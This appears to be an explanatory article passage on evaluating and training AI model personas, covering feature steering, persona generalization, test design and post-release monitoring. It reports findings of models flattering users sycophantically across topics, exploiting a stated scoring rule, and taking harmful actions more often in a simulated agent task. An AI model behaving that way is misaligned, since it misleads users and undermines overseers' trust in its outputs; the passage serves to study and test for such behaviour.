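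*From Representations to Behaviors* tested a wider range of outcomes, but in only one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers steered a single internal feature for each trait. They first measured how often the model recommended the high-trait option to users in the situations from TRAIT.

| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up | Prompted down | Prompted up |
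|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% | 61% | 76% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% | 21% | 57% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% | 13% | 22% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% | 40% | 62% |

Neither method was consistently stronger. Steering had a larger range for neuroticism, while the prompt had a larger range for extraversion and openness.

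The researchers also used SocialEval, a test of interpersonal skills in scripted social situations. The test is closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is, although the model still answers questions about a script. Steering conscientiousness up raised the score for managing responsibilities from 57% to 62%, as expected. Steering extraversion up lowered the score for ethical competence from 46% to 36%, and steering it down raised the score to 63%. A developer who steered extraversion up to make an assistant livelier could easily miss the drop in ethical competence.

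The researchers interpret the pattern of gains and losses as similar to the pattern in people. Some of this pattern is based on very few questions. The scores for artistic skill, for example, match 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13.

### How to verify a trained character

If a company trains a model to be a patient, encouraging tutor, it has to test directly whether the model lets students struggle with a problem before giving the answer, and whether it corrects their mistakes. A high agreeableness score or a warm tone would not show that it does either.

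The test conversations should contain no persona description, and any questionnaire should be given in a separate session. A useful comparison is with the original model given the character description in its prompt, since training may have the same effects as a prompt, except that they persist without it. The trained model should also be compared with one trained on the same conversations in a neutral tone, to separate the character's effects from the side effects of fine-tuning.

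The tutor also needs testing on subjects that were not in its training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, then measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. The two rates usually followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −0.5 for a and 0.5 for b, a model that shows the behaviour 84% of the time on the trained topic would show it about 50% of the time on the new one.

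For sycophancy, the rates on trained and new topics were almost equal, so a tutor that learns to flatter students about their essays may flatter them about mathematics too. Unsafe advice spread less, and training only the last few layers reduced its spread further. The line can help developers decide where to look, but it doesn't replace testing, because its slope varies between models. For unsafe advice, from extreme sports to medicine, one model's slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

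Tests that each ask a single question aren't enough, even if they cover different topics. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that character training made gpt-oss-20b less likely to exploit a stated scoring rule in one-turn tasks, for example by filling a thank-you note with words that earn points. The training made no such difference in a programming test, and two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a simulated agent task.

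Tests of untargeted traits should include the conditions most likely to reveal a conflict, such as a discouraged student who confidently gives the tutor a wrong answer. The company would learn very little from a few pleasant sample conversations, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 27%, about the size of the average effect of warmth, requires roughly 570 independent questions per model.

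Developers have to continue some monitoring after release because a model's character can change during a conversation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes an "Assistant Axis", a measure of how closely a model's activations match its default assistant persona. Movement away from that persona can coincide with undesirable behaviour, so developers could use the measure to choose which conversations to examine.

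### When a way of speaking is the goal

A developer may reasonably want only a consistent voice, such as a game character that always sounds sarcastic or a company assistant that sounds the same every day. Maiya and colleagues designed most of their tests to measure manner. Another model rated their trained personas more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. A developer with this goal would count it as a success if the training had no effect on how the model plays a bargaining game or chooses a gamble.

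Tone can also matter in its own right. A correct but curt answer fails someone who describes a bereavement, and the factual prompt in *FIGS* produced more failures of this kind.

But a developer who wants to change only a model's voice still has to show that its choices and accuracy have stayed the same, because the warm models were trained on rewrites that were supposed to preserve every fact. Before testing, the developer should decide how much change is acceptable, perhaps two percentage points more errors, and then run enough questions for the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit.
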